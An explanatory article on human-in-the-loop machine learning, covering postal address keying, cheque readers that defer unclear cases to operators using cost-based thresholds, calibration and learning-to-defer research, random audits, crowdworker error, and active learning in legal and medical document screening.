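# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: how people are built into learning systems and where they are needed

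## What human-in-the-loop machine learning means

Human-in-the-loop machine learning means building learning systems that regularly take people's judgements as input, during training, during use or both. People label examples for a program to learn from, decide the cases it cannot settle, or monitor it as it runs, with the power to stop it. Engineers, companies and lawmakers use the phrase for all of these jobs, although the jobs affect accuracy and safety in quite different ways.

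Letter sorting at the United States Postal Service is a plain example. A scanner takes a picture of the envelope, a computer reads the address and looks it up in a database, and the machine prints a barcode that guides every later sorting. When the computer finds no match, according to Srihari and Setlur's *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*, the picture goes to a Remote Encoding Center, where an operator, known as a keyer, types in the address, and the answer is sent back to the building that holds the letter. Keyers process an average of 879 images an hour, or about one every four seconds, according to The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union. One keyer saw an envelope addressed to the yellow house across from the gas station and, because it had a ZIP code, sent it on to the local post office in the hope that somebody there would know the house.

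In the 1990s the machines could read fewer than half of the addresses that went through them, but by 2024 they could read about 99 per cent, according to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). The last remaining centre, in Salt Lake City, still received about 2.3 million images a day and employed more than 730 people.

### How a model learns and when it passes a case on

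No programmer could write rules for every way people write a 4. Instead, developers collect many pictures of handwritten digits, and people attach the right answer, called a label, to each one. The model is a mathematical formula with a large number of adjustable settings. During training, a program feeds it a picture, compares its output with the label, and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this many times. The finished model can then read unlabelled pictures, as long as they resemble the ones it was trained on.

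Labelling, which postal engineers called "truthing", is slow and costly. In *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju planned a collection of a million handwritten images but budgeted for people to label only 100,000. They also built a tool that let two people label the same image and a third settle any disagreement. They wanted the labels to measure the address recognition system's error rate, but labels for training come from the same kind of work.

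A trained model usually gives a confidence score along with its answer, which is its own estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Suppose that one digit comes out as a 4 with a score of 0.97, and a messier one as a 4 with a score of 0.55. The operator of the system picks a threshold, say 0.90. The system accepts the first reading and passes the second to a person, a step known as deferral. A higher threshold gives people more work and lets fewer mistakes through, so the right setting depends on what a mistake costs. (In the postal system, the trigger that Srihari and Setlur describe is a failed match in the address database, which does the same job.)

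Sending only low-confidence answers to a person depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers with a score of 0.90, nine in ten should be right. If a wrong answer has a high score, no person reviews it.

### From the cockpit to the labelling platform

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than machine learning. In control engineering, a loop is a cycle in which a sensor measures the state of a machine, a controller compares it with the desired state, an actuator makes a correction, and the sensor measures the result. By the middle of the twentieth century, engineers were treating people as parts of such loops. Beals (1952), in *The human operator as a link in closed-loop control systems*, called on engineers and bioscientists to study the operator together. McRuer and Krendel (1962), in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, defined their subject as a closed-loop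 control system made up of a machine and an "actively participating human operator".

Smith (1967) wrote *Man in the Loop*, a volume of NASA's *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, about pilots who were literally part of a vehicle's control loop. Early aircraft were unstable unless a pilot made constant corrections. The autopilot later took over that task, and the pilot's main role became managing the aircraft's systems. Smith described two ways to study a pilot in the loop. Engineers could include the pilot in their equations like any other component, with a gain (how strongly the person responds to an error), a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and terms for anticipation and muscular lag. Or they could put a real person in a mock cockpit, simulate the vehicle on a computer, and see how well the person controlled it. Simulator builders still call the second arrangement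 "human in the loop".

Smith also saw a problem with pilots who merely stand by. Anyone who may have to take over a control loop must already be monitoring it actively, and a person may need 15 to 30 seconds to adjust to the behaviour of an unfamiliar system, which can be too long in an emergency.

Machine learning put people in a different kind of loop. Around 2000, an expert usually prepared the training data and an algorithm did the rest alone. Ware and colleagues (2001), in *Interactive machine learning*, proposed instead that users themselves build the classifier, a model that sorts things into categories. Fails and Olsen (2003), in *Interactive machine learning*, turned this into a cycle in which the user trains the model, looks at its classifications and corrects them.

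Their tool, Crayons, let a designer mark parts of a picture by painting over them. In one example, a designer who wanted to pick out skin painted a little skin and a little background, and the first classifier labelled too much of the hand as background. After the designer painted more skin where it had failed, the next version found most of the hand but also labelled some of the background as skin. Another round of painting fixed that. Twenty images held more than a million pixels, but the training set usually stayed around 100,000 because designers painted only what needed correcting. The method worked only if retraining was fast enough for the user to sit and wait for it. Knox, in *Interactive Machine Learning*, a set of MIT course slides, made this cycle part of the definition. The person sees the result of learning and, acting as a teacher, deliberately gives input that affects further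 learning.

Companies kept the cycle but replaced the designer with hired workers. O'Reilly's *Real-World Active Learning* describes Locu, a business-listings service that had to work out which listings referred to the same business. Its algorithm matched "Joe's Pizza" with "Joe's Pizzas" automatically. Harder pairs, such as "Joe's Pizza" and "Joe's Italian", went to workers on a platform called CrowdFlower, and their answers were added to the training data.

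In 2016 Lukas Biewald, co-founder and chief executive of CrowdFlower, described this practice in general terms in *Human-in-the-Loop is the Future of Machine Learning*. Biewald named two problems that companies run into, training data and accuracy, and proposed people as the solution to both. People create the labels that a model needs to learn. They also handle the hard cases, since Biewald estimated that reaching about 80 per cent accuracy is fairly easy but reaching 98 or 99 per cent is very difficult. For example, a cash machine reads most cheques but asks the customer to type in the amount when it can't read the handwriting. The typed amounts then become training data, and Biewald thought hard cases made the best training data.

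Biewald's company, CrowdFlower, connected businesses with more than five million workers, so his forecast that people would stay in the loop was also a forecast of demand for its product. But an academic review supports his account reasonably well. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives people the same two jobs, supplying training data and doing the tasks that are hard for computers, with the aim of an accurate model at the lowest cost.

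The weak spot in Biewald's account is the assumption that the 20 per cent of cases the model gets wrong are the same as the cases in its "low-confidence zone". The two groups overlap, but the model also makes some errors with confidence, and people who receive only the low-confidence cases will never correct those.

### Two loops and three roles

Biewald's cash machine runs two loops. The decision loop is the cycle in which a running system senses, decides and acts, with or without a person taking part. In the post office, it runs once per letter and consists of scanning the letter, reading the address, looking it up and printing the barcode. The learning loop, which is much slower, is the cycle in which a model's outputs prompt people to give answers that developers then use to retrain the model. An address typed by a worker can serve both loops by routing the letter and labelling the handwriting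 for training a later model. The Salt Lake City staff have worked in both loops. Their manager told The Postal Record that they had also done "image tagging for artificial intelligence".

Losing people would affect the keying loop immediately and the labelling loop only gradually. The address reader would keep working about as well as it does today if everyone stopped labelling, and would get worse only as addresses and handwriting changed. Without people keying, more than two million images a day would pile up unresolved.

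People take three roles in these loops. Teachers supply labels or corrections during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot is trained on their preferences. Deciders remain involved after training and settle the hard cases that the machine defers to them. Supervisors watch a machine that acts by itself and can override it, as a safety driver does in a self-driving test car.

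Letter sorting has teachers and deciders but hardly any supervisors. In the procedure that Srihari and Setlur describe, no person looks at a letter once the computer has found a match. The centre where the deciders work was expected to run for ten years when it opened in 1994, according to the Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016), but it was still running thirty years later. Between 1996 and 2004, by Srihari and Setlur's figures, the share of mail that the computers could encode rose from 35 to 90 per cent, and manual keying fell from 24 billion pieces a year to 6 billion. At the 2024 rate it would be under one billion. USPS attributes the decline partly to better machines and partly to people writing fewer letters by hand.

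In applied machine learning, "in the loop" first referred to people who teach the model and people who decide hard cases. Biewald's definition and Wu and colleagues' survey both describe these two roles. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, notes that the phrase often refers to interactive training, and treats help with individual decisions as a separate field. In *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (2023), Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues sort the designs by who controls the learning process. In active learning, for instance, the algorithm keeps control because it chooses which examples people label next.

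The idea of the human as a supervisor comes from the older tradition of cockpits and control rooms, as does the phrase's association with safety. A passenger who hears "human in the loop" thinks of a pilot rather than a contractor who labelled training photographs two years ago.

### When a person counts as in the loop

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a stricter, causal test for systems in use. A person is *in* the loop if the decision process can never produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is *on* the loop if the process produces decisions by default but they can step in to prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. A computer that acts only once somebody approves has a gate, while one that acts unless somebody objects within a set time has a switch, though the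 two may look much the same on screen.

Whether a person is in the loop depends on the process being considered. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for the lane change and on the loop for the route. The driver cannot intervene during the emergency braking but may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as a way of being on the loop in advance.

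Letter sorting does not fit this test neatly. Across all the mail, the keyers are not in the loop, since about 99 per cent of addresses need no help from them. They are not properly on the loop either, because they never see the letters the machine has read and so cannot correct its mistakes, and the letters that do reach them have no default answer to override. The test gives a clear result only if the unreadable letters are treated as a separate process. Those letters cannot be sorted without a keyer, so the keyer is in the loop. People who label a sample of past images to measure the reader's error rate, and adjust the reader when the rate is too high, would be on the loop with a delay. The scheme does not cover the teachers, because Baum and Laux deal only with systems in operation.

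A person can be in the loop by this test without being a safeguard. A clerk who must click "approve" on every decision is in the loop even if they click without looking. Baum and Laux use the word "oversight" only when people are prepared to monitor a running system and in a position to intervene. They therefore class oversight as a role on the loop, which matters for legal duties of oversight.

Other researchers classify systems by who makes the decisions. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue that many systems called human-in-the-loop are actually "AI in the loop", meaning that a person decides and the AI assists. A video recommender is human-in-the-loop because users may flag bad content, but the algorithm decides what to show after taking their feedback into account. By contrast, suppose a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic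 patient's injured knee, and software warns that steroids may be unwise for a diabetic. The physician either changes the prescription or explains that the patient's acute pain comes first. This is AI in the loop because the physician decides, and the treatment would go ahead without any software.

The distinction changes how one should judge a system. Accuracy is a fair measure of the recommender, but patients' health is a better measure of the physician's software, because a more accurate program might not help if physicians ignore or misread it. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary depends on the size of the task. Checking for drug interactions is well defined enough to automate, while the general diagnosis around it is not.

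The two proposals apply their labels in nearly opposite ways. Baum and Laux consider the physician in the loop because no prescription is issued without one. Natarajan and colleagues treat the same case as the main example of what "human in the loop" should not mean. Neither usage is wrong, but a reader who sees the phrase in a product description cannot tell which one the writer meant, if either.

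Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think this vagueness is useful to sellers. Their title is modelled on "greenwashing". A company mentions a human in the loop, and customers infer that somebody is keeping the system safe. They accept that interactive training is a loop, but object that nobody designed learning loops to provide oversight. A person who corrects a model during training improves its later answers on average, but has no power over any particular answer once the model is in use. For people who do take part in decisions, they cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together made worse decisions than the better of the two alone.

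They overstate some of their claims. They say that systems with learning loops are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings, which seems too sweeping because businesses were already using the method a decade earlier, although a mismatched pizzeria is a minor error. They also find no real loop in decision systems, because a decision does not normally feed back to the source of the information. That is fair for a credit score but plainly untrue of a car, because steering changes what its sensors detect next.

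"Human in the loop" works as the name of a family of designs, but it assures readers of nothing unless they also know whether the person acts in training or in decisions, and what evidence there is that the person's presence changes the outcome. Wilson and colleagues tell readers to ask both questions. The Postal Service has more than 700 people in its loop, but if the machine misreads a 4 as a 9 with high confidence, none of them sees the letter before it goes to the wrong house.

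## Cheque readers that hand unclear cases to people

A bank that reads cheques by machine has much the same problem as the post office, except that it can put a price on each mistake. It also knows roughly what it pays someone to type in an amount, so it can compare the two to work out which cheques a person should see.

In *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio describe a cheque reader they developed at AT&T Labs. NCR, which makes equipment for banks, built it into its back-office machines. A bank began using it in June 1996, and it went on to read millions of cheques a month.

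### One cheque through the machine

Suppose a customer deposits a handwritten cheque for 140 dollars. The program picks out the areas of the image that might hold the amount, which is hard because a cheque also carries a date and a serial number. It cuts the writing into pieces of ink, tries different ways of grouping the pieces into characters, and runs a neural network on each group. The network gives each possible character a penalty, which is lower for a better match. The program then discards any sequence that could not be an amount of money and picks the remaining one with the lowest total penalty.

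The program calculates the confidence score by converting each reading's total penalty into a weight, e^(−penalty), and dividing the weight of the best reading by the sum of all the weights. If only two readings are left, 140.00 with a penalty of 0.2 and 190.00 with a penalty of 2.9, their weights are 0.82 and 0.055, and the score for 140.00 is about 0.94.

If the bank's threshold is higher than that, the image goes to an operator, who types in 140.00. The bank then has the right amount and a labelled picture of a difficult cheque. Le Cun and colleagues trained the network on 500,000 pictures of single characters and then trained the system on whole cheques, labelled only with the correct amount, so the typed amount is the only label needed for retraining. The cash machines in Biewald's example collect such labels from customers.

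On a natural mix of business and personal cheques, the AT&T reader got 50 per cent right, got 1 per cent wrong and rejected 49 per cent, which were left to people. Banks considered a reader worth having once it could read half the cheques with less than 1 per cent error. That error rate is a share of all cheques. Of the 51 in every hundred that the machine decided, it got one wrong, or about 2 per cent. Machine-printed business cheques were easier. On 646 of them, the reader got 82 per cent right, rejected 17 per cent and got 1 per cent wrong, while its predecessor had rejected 31 per cent at the same error rate.

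### When to ask a person

In 1970, C. K. Chow, who had worked on character recognition in the 1950s, published the standard rule for setting the threshold. As given in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000), the rule is that the system rejects a case when the probability of its best answer is below a fixed threshold. The costs determine the threshold.

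Say a wrong amount costs the bank 20 dollars to put right, a keyed entry costs 50 cents, and the operator never makes a mistake. Let p be the probability that the machine's reading is right. Accepting the reading has an expected cost of 20 × (1 − p), and asking the operator costs 0.50. The bank should ask whenever

20 × (1 − p) > 0.50, which means 1 − p > 0.025.

A cheque should go to a person when its chance of error exceeds 2.5 per cent. In general, the threshold is the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. The 140-dollar cheque, with a 6 per cent chance of error, would cost about 1.20 dollars on average to accept, so it goes to the operator. As long as no decision affects the cost of another, choosing the cheaper option for each cheque gives the lowest total cost. Because the rule always sends the cheques most likely to be wrong, no other way of choosing the same number would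 leave fewer errors.

Operators also make mistakes. If they mistype 1 per cent of amounts, asking an operator costs 0.50 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.70 dollars, and the cut-off rises to 0.70 / 20, or 3.5 per cent. The machine now reads a cheque with a 3 per cent chance of error without asking.

At the same prices, the AT&T reader saves the bank a modest amount if its operators make no errors. Keying a hundred cheques by hand costs 50 dollars. With the reader, the bank pays 24.50 dollars to key 49 of them and 20 dollars for the reader's one error, a total of 44.50 dollars. If the operators err 1 per cent of the time, the cost rises to 70 dollars by hand and 54.30 dollars with the reader, so the reader saves more when the operators are less reliable.

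A bank can take a set of cheques with known amounts and plot, for every threshold, the share of cheques the machine would decide against the share of those it would get wrong. The error rate usually rises with the share automated. The AT&T result is one point on such a curve, with 51 per cent of cheques automated and 2 per cent of those wrong. Chow's rule picks the point where the next cheque has a 2.5 per cent chance of error (or 3.5 per cent with fallible operators). Most accepted cheques are clearer than the last one accepted, so their average error rate should be well below that. An average of 2 per cent therefore suggests that the reader was accepting some cheques that, at these prices, a person should have seen.

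Developers still choose thresholds from this curve. *Sem-Detect* (2026) presents a program that sorts scientific peer reviews by whether a person wrote them, an AI wrote them or an AI polished them. With a threshold of 0.80, the program classifies 79 per cent of the reviews by itself at 94.7 per cent accuracy and leaves the rest for people to check. The threshold is useful because a false accusation can do more harm than a missed case.

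### When the confidence score is wrong

Chow proved that the rule is optimal if the probabilities are exactly known. In practice they are estimates, as Fumera and colleagues point out, and bad estimates can be expensive. Suppose the reader gives a thousand cheques a score of 0.98 but only 900 of the readings are right. The score implies a 2 per cent chance of error, so the bank accepts them all and pays 2,000 dollars for a hundred mistakes. Having operators key all the cheques would have cost 700 dollars, including the cost of their own errors.

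The usual repair is to correct the scores by comparing them with results on a labelled set, so that 0.98 becomes 0.90. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a language model gave a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence and stated a confidence of 0.90. Calibration lowered this to 0.696, just under the threshold of 0.702, so the system deferred the question.

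One correction for all scores can't help much when the model is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others. Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each class. They tested this on remote-sensing images of English farmland, using a classifier that had to distinguish carrots, potatoes, sugar beets, stubble and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave better accuracy than a single one at rejection rates of up to 20 per cent. But they set the thresholds on the same test data they used for the comparison, which favours a method with five thresholds to adjust over a method with one.

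A cheque unlike anything in the training data is harder to catch. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejection for ambiguity, as when a digit could be a 4 or a 9, from rejection for novelty. The AT&T score suits ambiguity because it compares readings with one another. But if an unfamiliar layout produces two very poor readings, with penalties of 20 and 25, the better one still gets a score of 0.993.

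### Training the model around the person

The rule so far assumes that the operator has the same error rate on every cheque. Real operators read some cheques better than others. If the bank can estimate the operator's chance of error on each cheque, it should instead ask the operator only when the machine's chance of error is more than 2.5 percentage points higher. Suppose the machine would misread a smudged cheque 10 per cent of the time and the operator, who has to read the same smudge, 9 per cent. The machine should decide this cheque even though its reading is uncertain, because the difference is only 1 percentage point.

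Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this approach learning to defer. They proved that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the person does equally well on every example. In their illustration, a model has low confidence about an unpigmented melanoma but should still classify it if the doctor is even worse at spotting one.

They had no real decision-makers to test the deferring model on, so they simulated some. To simulate a judge predicting whether defendants would reoffend, they trained a second program on extra information, then flipped 30 per cent of its predictions for defendants below the average age. The deferring model sent this simulated judge more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. The best combinations of model and judge were more accurate than either alone, even though the judge was less accurate overall than the model.

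Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a way to do this with a small change to an ordinary classifier. A network that sorts pictures into ten classes gets an eleventh output, "defer". For each training example, the network minimises

−log P(correct class) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer).

If the person labelled the example correctly, training raises the network's scores for both the correct class and "defer". If the person got it wrong, training raises only the score for the correct class. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, at the optimum, the network defers when the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine. This is the cheque rule when asking an operator costs nothing, and their method also allows for a charge per question.

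Joint training can be more accurate than training the classifier alone, estimating the person's accuracy separately, and giving each case to whichever is more likely to be right. A classifier trained alone uses some of its capacity on cases the person could have handled. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of data and a model so simple that it can learn only one of them. If the person is perfect on one group, the model should learn only the other, but a model trained alone is fitted to both and does badly on each. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average.

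The gain was smaller with human labels. Mozannar and Sontag used small photographs, each labelled by about fifty crowdworkers, and drew one label per photograph at random to represent a typical person. That person was right 95.2 per cent of the time. Joint training brought the whole system to 96.3 per cent, while comparing confidence reached 95.1 per cent, no better than the person alone. Part of the gain came from asking the person more often, since the jointly trained system deferred 48 per cent of the pictures and the confidence comparison deferred 21 per cent. At the bank's prices, joint training would still be cheaper, at about 98 cents a picture against 1.08 dollars. It would become the more expensive method if each human answer cost more than about 86 cents.

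Mozannar and Sontag found that combining a model with a person affected bias as well as accuracy. In a test on offensive tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. The gap was only 3 points for a simulated moderator, but it grew to 45 points when the system gave each tweet to whichever of the two was more confident. Joint training did not reduce it significantly.

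These methods also assume a person's reliability stays the same. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, base the decision on the person's recent record as well, because fatigue changes how reliable people are. If the bank's operators go from 1 per cent errors in the morning to 3 per cent late in a shift, the cut-off should rise from 3.5 to 5.5 per cent.

### Deferral with language models

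A language model computes probabilities for each piece of its answer, but none of them is the probability that the whole answer is right. Developers often just ask the model how confident it is. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested this on a small model with two billion parameters. They compared its stated confidence with the output of a simple classifier they had trained to predict, from the model's internal state, whether an answer was correct.

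The model's stated confidence was better calibrated by the usual measure, with an average gap of 0.07 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.22 for the classifier. But it was nearly useless for deciding which answers to hand to a person. The model gave only eight different scores across 10,705 answers, and at a threshold of 0.5 the system accepted almost everything, right or wrong. The classifier's scores separated correct answers from wrong ones much better. With them, the system accepted 76 per cent of the correct answers at the same threshold, and 95 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct.

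To take an extreme case, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its good answers from its bad ones. A developer can correct scores that are uniformly too high or too low, as in the bank's case, but this won't change how the answers rank by confidence. For about 98 per cent of the test questions, the answer was in a passage supplied to the model. On the 164 questions without a passage, the classifier did no better than asking the model to grade its own answers.

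Another source of confidence is the record of people's past corrections. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used GPT-5-mini to sort cancer patients' drug histories into numbered stages of treatment. At each change of drugs, the model decides whether a new stage has begun. The system groups similar changes and estimates the chance that a decision is wrong as

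(decisions overturned + 4 × initial estimate) / (decisions reviewed + 4).

If the initial estimate was 0.25 and clinicians have overturned 6 of the 16 similar decisions they reviewed, the result is 7/20, or 0.35. The initial estimate dominates when there are few reviews, but its effect shrinks until it hardly matters as reviews accumulate.

Oni and colleagues simulated the process on 136 patients whom clinicians had already assessed. To reduce the share of patients with an uncorrected error to 5 per cent, clinicians had to review 45 per cent of patients with this method, 62 per cent when they went in order of the model's stated confidence, and 82 per cent when they went in random order. The method suits this task because the errors were concentrated. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 9 per cent of all changes but 34 per cent of the mistakes.

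People can also run out of time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes in the cost of asking the delay that each new question adds to the experts' queue, so the system defers less as the queue grows. If a backlog at the bank added 30 cents per cheque, asking would cost a dollar and the cut-off would rise to 5 per cent.

The system measured confidence by asking the model the same question twenty times and counting how many answers matched. On a set of medical exam questions, answers that matched all twenty times were right only 79 per cent of the time for one model and 68 per cent for a smaller one.

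### Confident errors and random audits

A running system can measure its accuracy only on the cases it hands to people, because nobody supplies the correct answer when it accepts its own. Saketos and colleagues show how this can leave an accuracy estimate permanently wrong. If a model gets a type of question right 60 per cent of the time, its first three reviewed answers will all be right about one time in five. A system that relies on the average so far will then estimate its accuracy at 100 per cent, accept every later answer of that type, and never receive the labels that would correct the estimate.

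The same thing can happen with cheques that carry a printed limit, such as "not to exceed 500 dollars". If the reader mistakes the limit for the amount and gives it a score of 0.99, no operator sees the cheque. The amounts that operators type, which go back into training, come from cheques with bad handwriting or smudges, so each new version gets better at those but may still misread every printed limit. A customer might complain, but the bank can hardly rely on complaints to measure its error rate.

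Biewald ran into a related problem while working on search at Yahoo!, according to O'Reilly. The team trained a ranking model only on labelled pages that the existing search algorithm had placed at the top of its results. The training data included little of the rest of the web, so the model could rate a junk page repeating "energy savings" a thousand times as highly relevant. It improved once the team labelled some pages of the kinds that had been missing and added them to the training data.

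The bank can remedy this by sending a small random sample of accepted cheques to operators, regardless of their scores. Out of 100,000 cheques, the AT&T reader would accept 51,000. Auditing 1 per cent of these means keying 510 more cheques, at a cost of 255 dollars on top of the 24,500 already spent on the rejected ones. At a 2 per cent error rate, the audit would find about ten mistakes and place the true rate between roughly 1 and 3 per cent. The operators should type the amount without seeing the machine's reading, because some would otherwise just agree with it.

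The audited cheques also repair the training data if the bank weights them properly. Operators see every rejected cheque but only one in a hundred accepted ones, so each audited cheque should count a hundred times as much as a rejected one. If a thousand accepted cheques had printed limits, about ten would appear in the sample, all of them wrong, and somebody would probably notice. A fault that affected only ten cheques would probably go unnoticed without a much larger sample or a longer wait.

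Saketos and colleagues use a more cautious estimate of the model's accuracy instead of an audit. For each level of confidence, their method takes the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, so it keeps sending questions to the experts until there is good evidence that the model can be trusted. This works well if the model's accuracy at each level never changes, as they assume. However, once the method starts accepting a type of answer, it largely stops collecting labels for it. A random audit would keep collecting them, so it could catch a new cheque design that appears a year later.

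### Locu and the errors people make

An audit is reliable only if the typed answers are correct. Locu, a business-listings service, sends difficult matches to crowdworkers. Its director of data, Adam Marcus, found that workers sometimes answer wrongly because they are bored, rushed or misled by the question. These answers go into the training data and can take hours to correct, so Locu's team puts the same question to several people and passes uncertain answers to more trusted workers. New recruits train for a week, and a trusted worker reviews their work.

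This is deferral from one person to another, and the bank's calculation applies to it too. If another opinion costs 50 cents and an error costs 20 dollars, the opinion is worth paying for only if it lowers the chance of error by more than 2.5 percentage points. It can't do that for an operator who mistypes 1 per cent of amounts. Deciding whether "Joe's Pizza" and "Joe's Italian" are the same restaurant is presumably more error-prone, and a wrong answer can cause further mistakes after retraining. The crowdsourcing specialist Patrick Philips recommends estimating how often workers err by comparing their work with a few examples labelled by an expert.

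Asking several people the same question helps less when they make the same mistake. Panos Ipeirotis, a crowdsourcing researcher at New York University, asked workers for the name of Neil Armstrong's wife and offered the choices "Apollo", "Gemini", "Laika", "None of the above" and "I do not know". Some chose Laika, the dog the Soviet Union sent into space. If five workers agree on such an answer, the system treats it as reliable. Ipeirotis concluded that workers did not like to admit ignorance, and that "Skip" would have been a much better option than "I do not know".

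## Document screening in which the machine chooses what people label

A cheque reader in use passes the cheques it can't read to a person. A document-screening program involves people earlier, while it is still learning, by selecting the documents a person should label next. This method, called active learning, is worthwhile when labels are expensive and most documents would add nothing new to the model's training.

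Lawsuits often create that situation. One side demands every document on some subject, and the other side must find them. In a mock lawsuit written to test search methods, the request covered everything a company had on fantasy football and gambling on football, which was about 8,850 of its 723,537 documents. Medical researchers face a similar search when they write a systematic review, a summary of all the studies on a question. They collect thousands of titles and abstracts from databases and discard nearly all of them. Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds. Low recall can bias the review's conclusion about a treatment.

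*TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes the usual screening cycle, as built into a browser tool for medical reviews. A person labels a few records as relevant or irrelevant. The program trains a classifier on those labels, estimates how likely each remaining record is to be relevant, and shows the person the most likely ones first. After each new label, it retrains and reorders the rest. Each label both decides whether a record is relevant and trains the classifier.

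### Ten questions instead of seven hundred

Suppose a lawyer has 1,000 emails sorted by date. A secret deal began on some unknown day, and every email from then on is relevant. The lawyer can tell from reading an email whether the deal had begun.

The program asks about email 500. If the deal had begun by then, the first relevant email is number 500 or earlier, so the program next asks about email 250. If not, it asks about email 750. Each answer halves the range. The cut-off can fall in 1,001 places, counting the cases in which all or none of the emails are relevant. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, so ten labels are always enough.

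If the lawyer instead labelled ten emails at random, about 180 emails around a cut-off near the middle would remain in doubt. To find the exact cut-off, the lawyer would have to label both the last irrelevant email and the first relevant one. The lawyer would need to label about 700 emails at random to have an even chance of including both.

The example makes two assumptions that favor active learning. The first is that the lawyer never errs. If the lawyer misjudges email 500, the program searches the wrong half, and nine correct answers afterwards won't correct the mistake. The second is that the documents come in an order that separates relevant from irrelevant. In a real collection, the model has to learn that order from the labels, so the savings are usually much smaller.

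### Which document to ask about

Email 500 is the best first question because either answer is equally likely. Uncertainty sampling applies the same idea to any classifier by asking about the document whose label the model is least sure of. A common measure of this is entropy,

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the model's probability for label y and the sum runs over all possible labels. A document with a 0.5 chance of being relevant has an entropy of 1 bit. At 0.9 the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 0.99 it is only 0.08. With two labels, the rule simply picks the document closest to 0.5, so the formula matters more when there are three or more. It also explains the ten questions: choosing among 1,001 equally likely cut-offs takes 9.97 bits, and a yes-or-no answer supplies one bit at most.

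Query by committee trains several models on the same labels, each in a slightly different way, and selects the document on which they disagree most for a person to label. If five models split three to two on one contract and agree on another, the person labels the first. Halving works the same way if every cut-off that fits the answers so far counts as a committee member, because the middle email splits them evenly, which is the most they can disagree. A committee is useful when a single model's confidence scores are poor or missing, but training several models takes more computation than training one.

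Both rules aim at a good classifier. A law firm usually wants the documents themselves, which is a reason to ask about the document most likely to be relevant. This rule is called relevance sampling. If the guess is right, the lawyer has labelled a document that somebody had to read anyway. David Lewis and William Gale compared relevance sampling with uncertainty sampling in 1994. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) reports that they concluded uncertainty sampling generally works better when relevant documents are common, and relevance sampling works well when they are rare.

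The choice also depends on whether people will keep reviewing documents after the classifier is trained. If they label documents only to train a classifier that will later work alone, uncertainty sampling is the natural rule. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) uses it to train classifiers on medical articles because it had performed best in earlier simulations. If a person will read every document before it counts as relevant, the documents most likely to be relevant should come first.

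### A test on eight legal searches

Lawyers call the whole practice technology-assisted review. Cormack and Grossman's 2014 paper, *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, compared three ways of doing it. Continuous active learning shows reviewers the documents most likely to be relevant, retrains on their labels, and repeats until the review ends. Simple active learning trains a classifier by uncertainty sampling, then stops training and gives reviewers the documents with the highest scores. Simple passive learning does the same, but trains on randomly chosen documents.

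Cormack and Grossman ran all three methods on eight searches, four from the mock lawsuit and four from real legal matters. The collections held between about 294,000 and 1.1 million documents, of which 0.25 to 3.92 per cent were relevant. Every run used the same learning algorithm and batches of 1,000 documents. They simulated the reviewer with labels that human reviewers had recorded earlier, including mistakes, and measured the results against more carefully checked labels.

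To find 75 per cent of the relevant documents in all eight searches, reviewers had to read about 75,000 documents with continuous active learning, 83,000 with uncertainty sampling and 365,000 with random training. For the fantasy football search alone, the figures were 11,000, 13,000 and 35,000.

The totals for uncertainty sampling and random training are lower than a user could expect in practice, because they assume that training stopped at the best possible point, which is known only in hindsight. In one search, stopping uncertainty sampling after 2,000 training documents meant reading 237,000 documents to reach the target, while stopping after 5,000 meant reading 7,000. Continuous active learning doesn't require anyone to choose when to stop training. Cormack had helped devise it, but the assumption about stopping favored the other methods. A poor starting sample can still greatly increase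 the reading it requires. When Cormack and Grossman replaced the opening keyword search with 1,000 random documents, the sample for one search contained only two relevant ones, and the reading needed rose from 6,000 documents to 637,000.

These savings don't apply to a review that needs 95 per cent recall. Progress slowed noticeably at about 70 per cent recall, and Cormack and Grossman gave the reading totals only for 75 per cent.

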